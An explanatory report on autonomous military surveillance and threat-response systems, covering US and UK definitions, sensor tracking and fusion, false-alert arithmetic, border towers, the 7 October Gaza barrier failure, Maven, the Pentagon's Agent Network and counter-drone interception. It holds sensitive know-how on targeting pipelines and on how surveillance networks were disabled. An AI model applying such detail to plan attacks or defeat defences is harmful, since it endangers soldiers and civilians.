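# Autonomous systems in military surveillance and threat response: cybersecurity and ethical risks

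## What autonomous surveillance and response systems are

Autonomous surveillance and response systems are machines and software that watch an area, pick out possible threats and, in some cases, act against them with little or no human involvement. Armed forces are the main users, though border guards and police operate unarmed versions. Examples include a drone that keeps its camera on a moving lorry, a ship's gun that shoots down a missile faster than a sailor could react, and a program that sorts through hours of video and recommends targets to an officer.

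### The chain from detection to assessment

Each of these systems carries out one or more steps of the same process: detect, track, identify, decide, act and assess. Armed forces use several versions of this list under different names, and often call it a "kill chain" when the action is an attack.

At an air base that expects attack by small drones, a radar or radio receiver detects something in the sky. Software tracks it by joining successive detections into a path. Cameras and other data help identify it as a bird, a friendly aircraft or a hostile drone. A person or software then decides whether to engage it and with what. The base acts, perhaps by jamming the drone's radio link or by firing a gun or an interceptor. Finally, the sensors check whether the drone has come down or needs a second shot.

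Engineers can build machines for each of these steps, so rules largely determine how many a machine may take alone. In the United States, the rules start with the Department of Defense policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects what to attack. The machine may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the munition on its final approach (terminal guidance).

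The directive allows more autonomy in defending a base with people on it. When an attack is too fast or too large for an operator to approve each shot, a weapon may select and engage incoming "materiel" (equipment, as opposed to people) on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. Such weapons are exempt from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons require. An officer at such a base might therefore approve every shot on a quiet night, but let the weapon decide when forty drones arrive together.

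### Automated, autonomous and the place of the human

*Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for British legislators from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system performs set tasks within limits that humans have fixed. An autonomous system, by a definition the briefing takes from a British defence laboratory, uses AI to determine its own course of action and can respond to situations it was not programmed for. An alarm that sounds whenever something crosses a line is automated, whereas a drone following a car is autonomous if it works out its own way round an unexpected obstacle. The briefing adds that many experts see automation and autonomy as a spectrum and disagree about where particular systems sit on it.

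The US directive defines autonomy differently. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, whether or not it uses AI. A ship's gun running on decades-old radar logic can therefore be "automated" under the British definition and "autonomous" under the American one. The American test is easier to apply because it depends only on what the weapon does after someone switches it on.

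A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. A missile sent after one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to search a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a human chose both the model and the valley. Britain's Dual Mode Brimstone missile, which crews can program to search an area and strike vehicles there, could be either, depending on whether the crew had selected the vehicles beforehand.

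In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained in July that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Much of the confusion comes from applying the word "autonomous" to whole machines. An MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed US drone, can fly itself, but a human decides whether it fires. Whether the Reaper is autonomous therefore depends on which function is being discussed. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology also notes that a single system may have several modes that need different amounts of human input.

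The usual terms for the human's role also apply to functions. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts unless the person watching stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part after activation.

These labels are imprecise. A homing missile may lose all contact with its crew after launch and still strike a target that a human selected, which is why the directive classes many "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous. Even with nobody in the loop, someone chose where and when to switch the weapon on. A supervisor on the loop needs enough time to intervene. The directive calls for operators to be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is hard to do against a missile that arrives in seconds. The dispute over "meaningful human control" is mainly about how much time and understanding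 the human needs.

### The main kinds of system

The table sorts the systems by function. The last column gives the usual arrangement, since a change of mode can alter it.

| Function | Fielded example | What the machine does | What a human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drones and towers | MQ-9 Reaper (United States) | Flies parts of its mission and collects video | Directs the sensors and authorises any strike |
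| Decision-support software | Maven Smart System (United States) | Analyses images and other data, flags possible targets | Decides whether to act on the output |
| Close-in air defence | Phalanx naval gun (Britain, United States) | In automatic mode, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles | Switches the mode on, watches, can stop it |
| Counter-drone systems | LIDS with Coyote interceptors (US Army) | Detects and tracks drones; the interceptor homes in | Confirms the threat and orders the launch |
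| Loitering munitions | Harpy (Israel) | Waits over an area and dives on radars it finds | Chooses the area and launches |
| Ground and sea robots | Armed ground robots (Ukraine) | Carries the cameras and the gun | Usually drives and fires by remote control |

Real systems span more than one row of the table. Israel, for example, uses fixed gun posts on its borders that combine a surveillance tower with a weapon. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology says these posts can aim and fire automatically at approaching people and vehicles. Soldiers may not operate them that way in practice.

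Unlike the other systems, decision-support software has no weapon, so it falls outside the US directive. But it may influence who becomes a target, so according to the British briefing it raises many of the same ethical questions. Its use is likely to grow. Breaking Defense reports that a Pentagon project called Agent Network is to develop semi-autonomous software agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

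### Why armed forces want autonomy

Speed is the oldest reason for making these systems autonomous. Automatic air defences react to incoming missiles faster than a human operator can, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology cites an estimate that 89 countries use them. This speed also worries some analysts. In a war game run by the research institute RAND, widespread AI and autonomy led to inadvertent escalation, partly because decisions were made faster.

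Scale is another reason to use autonomous systems. *A killer robot revolution*, The Week's digest of press reports, puts Russian production at more than 6 million drones a year. It prices Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone at about $35,000, and the Patriot and THAAD interceptors that US forces have used up against waves of such drones at $4 million to $12 million a shot, roughly 110 to 340 times as much. These figures support the use of cheap weapons, which can have human pilots. Autonomy becomes useful when there are too few pilots. In a British trial in 2020, one operator controlled a swarm of 20 drones.

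Radio jamming is another reason to use autonomy, since a drone that can finish its task alone does not need its pilot's signal. Russia has fielded an alternative, drones that trail miles of thin fibre-optic cable so that the pilot stays in control without a radio link that can be jammed. Processing data on board also cuts the radio traffic that could reveal a unit's presence. However, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that the machine must then behave as expected while nobody monitors it.

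The remaining motive is to keep soldiers out of danger. Ukrainian ground robots clear mines, carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and attack positions with machine guns. Remote control protects soldiers as well as autonomy does, as long as the link to the operator holds. Some experts fear that leaders will be more willing to use force when their own soldiers are not at risk.

### How far fielding has gone

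By late 2026, uncrewed weapons are used throughout the war in Ukraine, but most of the drones over the front still have remote pilots. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones; The Week gives "up to 90%". Neither figure separates drones steered by human pilots from drones that chose their own targets.

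How common autonomous weapons are depends on the definition. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, call fully autonomous weapons, completely beyond human control, largely a conceptual possibility. Under the US directive's less demanding definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades, in guns like Phalanx and munitions like Harpy. Attacks by drones that choose their own human targets remain rare, or at least hard to prove. In 2022 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found that the reported cases were few and contested. The Week mentions that in August 2026 a Russian drone "believed to have been fully guided by AI" killed three civilians outside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. That belief is hard to confirm because onlookers cannot tell from a strike whether software or a distant pilot chose the target.

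The United States is buying autonomous systems quickly by its own standards. The Army has delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that troops launch from aircraft or vehicles, to 11 divisions and three task forces, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that the Air Force and Navy are developing semi-autonomous drones to fly beside crewed fighters, and that the military already uses uncrewed vessels to watch the seas around the Middle East. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The office surveyed ten officials, each from a different project, and six had identified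 risks in using their systems in operations.

The most visible sign of US ambition in this field is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. The four-star command would spread autonomous and robotic equipment across the services. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, the top level of military headquarters. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the interim effort, Project Agincourt, which is to prepare the command and try out a faster way of buying weapons. Operators, engineers and companies would work in short development cycles and test equipment in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat.

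Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo of 30 November that sets deadlines for Project Agincourt (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon aims to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 and promises the president a nominee for commander by 7 January.

Accounts differ on how much of this needs congressional approval. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by law. The National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing powers and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander and that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The second account is more specific and fits the memo, which says the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress passes no new law. A Senate bill would authorise a similar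 Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, but Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) still listed that provision among the unresolved differences with the House on 17 November.

Funding is also uncertain. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That money would come through a separate budget bill, which Defense Daily now describes as at a dead end. The Senate's regular spending bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work.

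### The aims of cybersecurity and the duties of the law of war

Every step of the chain depends on software, and many depend on radio. Security engineers judge such systems by three aims. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data, so an enemy who taps a drone's video feed breaches it. Integrity means data and commands are genuine and unaltered, so a false radar track that sends an interceptor after nothing violates it. Availability means the system works when its users need it, which a jammed control link prevents. An attacker who takes over a drone first breaks its integrity, because the drone now accepts commands from someone unauthorised.

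The law of war imposes duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever machine they use. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military targets. The defenders of a base may shoot down an enemy attack drone, but not a civilian airliner. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, as it might be if shooting down one small observation drone would drop burning debris on a crowded market. The duty to take precautions requires feasible steps to spare civilians, such as waiting until that drone has drifted over open ground, if the defenders can safely wait.

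A single intrusion can defeat both a security aim and a legal duty. If an attacker alters aircraft identification data so that a medical helicopter appears on the base's screens as an enemy aircraft, an operator who follows every procedure may still approve a shot that kills people protected by the legal principle of distinction.

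## How machines detect and track

Surveillance software turns raw sensor signals into alerts in several steps. It finds objects in the signals, follows them over time, combines data from different sensors, labels each object and decides whether to notify someone. An error in an early step can carry through the later ones and appear on the operator's screen as fact.

### From sensor to label

Suppose a small drone approaches a base at dusk while gulls circle nearby. The base may have several kinds of sensor, each with its own blind spots.

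| Sensor | What it measures | Strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light | Shape, colour, markings | Darkness, fog, smoke, glare |
| Infrared camera | Heat from objects | People and engines at night, through some smoke | Warm backgrounds, heavy rain, little detail |
| Radar | Echoes of its own radio pulses | Distance and speed in most weather | Clutter: echoes from birds, waves and swaying trees |
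| Radio receiver | The target's own transmissions | Direction, sometimes the drone's model | Drones that transmit nothing |
| Microphones | Sound | Cheap, no line of sight needed | Wind, traffic, short range |

*Detection* separates objects from background. Radar software typically compares the echo from each small patch of sky with the echoes around it, and reports a detection when that echo is stronger by a set margin. For camera images, engineers train a neural network on labelled pictures until it can draw a box around each object and attach a confidence score. One such network can need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the Pentagon's Project Maven. At long range, a drone or a gull may fill only a few pixels, so the software can miss the drone or mistake the gull for a drone.

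*Tracking* links detections from one moment to the next. The software predicts where each object should be, looks for a new detection near that point and corrects its estimate:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1. It is small when the sensor is noisy and large when the prediction is uncertain. If the software predicts that the drone is at 1,000 metres, the radar measures 1,020 metres and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 1,005 metres. Engineers call the standard version of this method a Kalman filter. It produces a track with a position, speed and heading. However, when the drone and a gull cross paths, the software may swap their identities. If the drone disappears behind a hangar, the software may register it as a new object with no history when it reappears.

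*Fusion* merges tracks from several sensors into one. If two sensors have typical errors of 30 and 40 metres, and those errors are independent, weighting each sensor by its reliability reduces the error to 24 metres, because 1/24² = 1/30² + 1/40². This only works if the sensors share an accurate clock and map, since a misaligned camera can make one drone appear as two. A subtler error occurs when the same report arrives by two routes and the software counts it as independent confirmation, which makes the track look more certain than it is.

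*Classification* labels the track, for example as "bird" or "quadcopter", based on its shape, heat, movement or radio signal. Many image models detect and classify objects in the same pass. A model trained to recognize only ten kinds of object may label an eleventh kind as one of the ten. A confidence score of 0.9 cannot be read as a 90% chance of being right unless engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes. An enemy can also deliberately cause wrong labels. Even a correct label does not show intent, since a hobbyist and an attacker may fly the same type of quadcopter.

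A system can send its imagery elsewhere for processing or process it on board. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that military radio links can struggle to carry large volumes of high-resolution imagery. On-board processing needs hardware that takes up space and drains the battery.

### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

The last step is the *alert*. The software notifies an operator when an object's score passes a threshold, often combined with rules about the object's position and heading. A system with low error rates can still produce mostly false alerts if real threats are rare.

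Take an illustrative system that sees 100,000 moving objects a day, of which 10 are threats. It catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects. On an average day:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 = 0.94%, or about 1 in 106

Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real, but people who hear "95% of threats caught" tend to expect most alerts to be real. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns inspectors who use cameras to look for structural damage about the same error.

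Someone has to check these alerts. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a rate of 12 alerts an hour for an analyst watching computer networks. Checking a day's alerts at that pace would take 84 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts, and would find nine or ten threats. Checking a video clip may be quicker, but the analyst would still reject about a hundred alerts for each real threat.

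Raising the threshold cuts the false alerts and lets more threats through. The error rates below are also illustrative:

| Threshold | Threats caught | Harmless objects flagged | False alerts a day | Threats missed a day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 5,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 506 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 106 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 100 | 2 | 1 in 14 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 10 | 5 | 1 in 3 |

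The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed detection would be and what happens after an alert. A low threshold may make sense if an alert only turns a camera, but it would be reckless if an alert fired a gun.

A second sensor helps when its errors are independent of the first's. If two such sensors, a radar and a camera, scan 100,000 objects that include 10 threats, and each catches 95% of threats and flags 1% of harmless objects, requiring both to agree leaves about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones. In practice, sensors share many errors. Both will correctly report a man carrying a long object across a field, but neither can distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a spade.

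Collecting more data about each person can lead a surveillance system to flag more innocent people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited, and flags anyone who matches at least 15 suspicious patterns. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one pattern, and so matches five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226. If it checked 2,000 facts with the same threshold, it would flag more than 83,000. Raising the threshold to 20 in the original system would bring the expected number below one, but the system would then miss any real suspect who matched 15 to 19 patterns. The model assumes that matches are independent, but real movements and purchases often are not.

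### Border towers

US Customs and Border Protection uses the whole pipeline in its Autonomous Surveillance Towers along the border with Mexico. The agency first tried them near San Diego in 2018, and their maker, Anduril, said in 2024 that it had deployed 300. Each tower is about 10 metres tall and runs on solar power, so agents can place it away from the electricity grid.

The radar scans a wide area for movement. When it detects something, the tower points a camera at it, and onboard software classifies the object as, for example, a person, an animal or a vehicle. If the object is of interest, the tower tracks it and sends an alert with its location to Border Patrol agents, who decide whether to go there. Agents therefore no longer have to watch dozens of mostly empty video feeds.

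Clutter caused trouble for SBInet, an earlier "virtual fence" of towers in Arizona, whose radars reacted to rain. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled the project in 2011, after spending about $1 billion to cover 53 miles. Image classification helps with clutter because a camera can show that a moving object is a bush. But the camera cannot see behind a ridge, and the label "person" does not distinguish a smuggler from a rancher or a lost hiker.

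There is little evidence on how well border surveillance technology works. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that the Border Patrol could not yet fully quantify what its surveillance equipment contributed, partly because agents recorded its role inconsistently. That finding predates the autonomous towers, but an alert count is also a weak measure of their contribution because it gives little indication of how many people crossed undetected.

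### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel's barrier around Gaza relied on the same kind of equipment on a larger scale. The upgraded version, finished in December 2021, ran for about 65 kilometres and combined a fence and an underground wall with cameras, radars, buried sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Soldiers watched the feeds and operated the guns from control rooms, so the army could keep fewer troops along the barrier.

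On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets and sent small drones against the barrier's observation and communications towers. The drones dropped explosives on cameras, antennas and the remote-controlled guns, while gunmen shot out other cameras. Fighters then broke through the barrier in dozens of places with explosives and bulldozers. They overran the base at Nahal Oz, where soldiers monitored part of the border, and attacked the divisional headquarters at Re'im, which disrupted command just as the army needed to locate the attackers. The attackers killed about 1,200 people that day and took about 250 hostages.

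The Gaza barrier had many sensors, but they depended on a small number of towers, links and control rooms. Twenty cameras that each fail independently 1% of the time will almost never all fail together, but if they all send their pictures through one mast, a single explosive on that mast cuts off every camera. In cybersecurity terms, Hamas attacked the system's availability with cheap drones and rifles, and did not need to hack it or fool its software.

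Better towers alone might not have prevented the disaster. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers judged it beyond the group's abilities. In the months before the attack, border observers using the sensors also reported unusual training near the fence, but commanders discounted their warnings. Once the sensors failed, too few soldiers were nearby to take over.

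### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System gathers data from whole theatres of war, rather than the strip of land a border tower watches, and also proposes strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because it had far more drone video than analysts could watch. In testimony to Congress in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled sixteen-hour days in front of drone feeds (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

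*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, is the most detailed public account of Maven, software built mainly by the data company Palantir that puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in the images. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Analysts can check and correct the labels.

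In Maven, a user can select a detected target and ask which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. The system ranks the options by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Maven also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

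Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Tom's Hardware reports that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

The 2026 war with Iran was Maven's largest test. According to CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) puts the total at 13,000 in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day. Harper also reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

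These numbers measure speed and volume. The claims about speed vary. Stanley told Congress that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, a page later, that it had cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours, though the two phrases may refer to different tasks. Neither shows how many targets were correct. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reported that, by the war's second month, the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role in a US strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed more than 170 people, mostly children.

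### How accurate Maven has been

Published accuracy figures for Maven are old and conflicting. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, says that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, and that special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Both figures could be true, because a model may find 80% of the people in a video even if most of the objects it marks are rocks and shadows, just as most alerts in the earlier calculation were false.

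Accuracy also depends heavily on place. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people were harder to distinguish against thick jungle than against dusty ground. The models also performed poorly in snow in Ukraine and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Neural networks learn from examples, so they can fail on a new background or a damaged vehicle even when a human would recognise the object at once. For Ukraine, the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen.

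Long after that deployment began, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, an area ten kilometres by ten would have about 1,000 false detections. Analysts can discard many of them, but only if they have time.

Maven has also detected a person faster than a human analyst did. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, it detected him in less than a second. Software that did this reliably could save lives, but one test on recorded video is not enough to tell how often it would.

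Evidence from actual strikes does not settle whether AI makes targeting more accurate or reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. These findings weaken the Pentagon's case but do not show that Maven caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out more of them. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no error rate.

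### The Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which adds AI agents to this process. An agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching databases and drafting a plan. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building on the technology behind Maven. The department says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

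Maven's models mostly mark what is already visible in an image. The agents are meant to go further. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the first uses. Predictions about rare events face the same false-alarm problem as detections, and they are harder to check because there may be nothing to look at yet. An agent could also turn a doubtful detection into a well-written option that omits the original confidence score.

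Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, that a language model performs limited computation for each piece of text it produces and so cannot reliably solve problems that need more. The argument is strongest when the model works out the answer itself. An agent can instead pass a route or fuel calculation to ordinary software, though it still has to choose the right data and read the result correctly.

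The agents may be harder to monitor than to build. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that monitoring every agent's performance is a major challenge. Stanley testified in May that more than 60,000 agents had already been deployed through the department's general AI platform, mostly for work other than targeting.

Pentagon targeting guidance, revised in April without public disclosure, envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The guidance warns against over-reliance on AI output and suggests that AI could compare data from several platforms to check whether a target is what it seems. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that even an automated check against public maps could flag anomalies for a human to review.

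## How machines respond to a threat

After software has built and labelled a track, a crew or a computer must choose a response. This involves ranking the threats, checking them against rules, assigning a weapon, releasing it and assessing the result. Computers can do all of this within seconds, so armed forces must decide how much to leave to them.

### From track to shot

*Threat ranking* puts the most urgent tracked object first. The simplest measure of urgency is time to arrival, which is distance divided by closing speed. Suppose a base tracks a drone 3 km away approaching at 50 metres per second, a slower drone 2 km away at 20 metres per second and a missile 12 km away at 300 metres per second. They would arrive in 60, 100 and 40 seconds, so the missile ranks first even though it is farthest away. Better software also estimates where each object will land and how much damage it could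 do there.

The *rules of engagement* state when a unit may fire. Commanders write them in advance, and technicians turn some of them into settings, such as a minimum speed or a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft. According to Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future*, US Army crews may respond rapidly to ballistic missiles, but the rules for slower aircraft and cruise missiles would have to change to allow an equally rapid response. The difference makes sense because a ballistic missile has nobody on board, while an unknown aircraft may be an airliner.

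Air-defence crews tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones partly by *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The unit sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers with the right code. An aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, since its transponder may have failed or the unit may lack the day's codes. Patriot, the US Army's main air- and missile-defence system, sends these queries itself and shows its conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and 18 countries operate the system, according to CSIS's *Patriot*.

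*Weapon assignment* matches weapons to targets. One common approach is to choose the match with the lowest expected damage:

expected damage = sum over all targets of (value of what the target threatens × chance that every shot at it misses)

Suppose one drone is heading for a fuel depot worth 10 points and another for a shed worth 1, and the base has three interceptors that each hit 80% of the time. Sending two at the depot's attacker and one at the shed's gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6 points. Sending all three at the depot's attacker raises the expected loss to 1.08 points, because the shed is then certain to be destroyed. The computer finds the best split instantly, but it uses point values that people chose beforehand. If civilians have since taken shelter in the shed, the computer will still use the old value of 1.

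After *release*, sensors do a *damage check* by looking for debris or a vanished track. A crew can save ammunition by firing one missile and checking the result before firing another, or save time by firing two at once.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

Many air-defence weapons let the crew choose how much the machine does.

| Mode | What the machine does | What the human does | If the human does nothing |
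|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | At most, shows targets | Picks the target, aims and fires | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Tracks, ranks and prepares the shot | Authorises each engagement | No shot |
| Automatic | Also fires when a target meets its criteria | Watches and can halt the engagement | The weapon fires |

As the last column shows, a distracted or overloaded operator may let a missile through in semi-automatic mode or fail to stop a wrong shot in automatic mode.

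The *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) covers both close-in guns, such as Russia's AK-630M, and longer-range missiles, such as THAAD. The risk of automatically firing on friendly aircraft differs between the two. A close-in gun reaches only a few kilometres and fires in the last seconds before impact, usually over open sea. Few friendly aircraft there fly straight at a warship at missile speed. A Patriot missile reaches much farther, into airspace that friendly pilots use.

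In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was less other traffic than Patriot faces. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, calls the automatic mode's firing logic "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for step-by-step human control, so crews switched it on. Hawley argues that the Army came out of the war with too much confidence in it.

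### The time budget

How much a human can do depends on how far away the sensor first detects the threat. For a missile skimming the sea, the limit is the curve of the Earth. The *radar horizon*, the greatest distance at which a radar can see an object above that curve, is roughly:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with heights in metres

A ship's radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the sea from 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) = 27.6 km away. At 300 metres per second, the missile reaches the ship 92 seconds later. In the calculation, 4.47 and 2.24 are the square roots of the two heights in metres, and the factor 4.12 allows for the slight downward bending of radio waves in the atmosphere.

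| Threat | First detection | Speed | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 5 m, radar at 20 m | 27.6 km | 300 m/s | 92 seconds |
| Same missile, radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m | 235 km | 300 m/s | 13 minutes |
| Small drone near a base | 3 km | 50 m/s | 60 seconds |

Waves and weather can hide the missile even after it crosses the horizon. The horizon hardly matters for the small drone, which may be in the radar's line of sight at 20 km but return too weak an echo for the radar to detect.

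The crew cannot spend all 92 seconds deciding. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 km away and its interceptor averages 600 metres per second. The missile crosses the 5 km line after 75 seconds and the interceptor needs 8 seconds to get there, so the ship must fire by second 67. If the software takes 10 seconds to form and label the track, the crew has 57 seconds to decide. To leave time for a 5-second damage check and a second shot, the ship must fire its first interceptor by second 47, which leaves the crew 37 seconds.

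An operator has even less time for each drone when several arrive together. If examining and approving each target takes 15 seconds, the operator can handle at most four in 60 seconds. When ten arrive together, the other six will reach the base before anyone has looked at them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses the Phalanx gun to make the same point, that as combat speeds up, humans in or on the loop may become liabilities because of their reaction time.

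Ukraine's mobile fire groups are crews who shoot at drones from vehicles. Faster Russian drones can cut the time they have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Speed alone cannot explain so large a drop, because a drone would have to fly at 500 metres per second, well above the speed of sound, to cover 3 km in six seconds. The crews presumably also notice these drones later or have them within range for a shorter time.

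### Counter-drone systems

A counter-drone system may use jammers, guns, missiles, or other drones that ram the target or explode beside it. Operators prefer the cheapest method that will work in time.

Ukraine has built a new layer of air defence from interceptor drones. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) dates the effort to April 2024, when the state technology cluster Brave1 asked companies for a drone that could catch targets flying at up to 150 km/h. Interceptors now cost an estimated $1,000 to $2,000 each. Even if each kill took three $2,000 interceptors, it would cost $6,000, about a sixth of the price of a Shahed and a tiny fraction of the price of a Patriot missile.

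How much the human operator does varies between systems. With the US Army's LIDS, which American units have used in the Middle East, the operator's part largely ends with the launch order. In Ukraine, a human pilot often steers the interceptor towards the target by video. In June 2026 a developer in the Brave1 cluster claimed to have automated 95% of the process from launch to kill, according to 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026). That figure is not a success rate, and the remaining 5% could include the decision to attack.

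More than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv fire at jet-powered Shahed drones on their final approach, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). A computer can aim at such targets faster than a gunner can, even if a person still chooses what to shoot.

Ukraine publishes interception rates often, and the type of target makes a large difference.

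| Period in 2026 | Target | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| October | Conventional Shaheds | 89% |
| October | Jet-powered Shaheds | 66% |
| 22–28 November | Conventional Shaheds and decoys | 91% |
| 22–28 November | Jet-powered Shaheds | 77% |
| 29 October–4 November | Lancet and Molniya drones | 91% |
| September–November | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | 8% |

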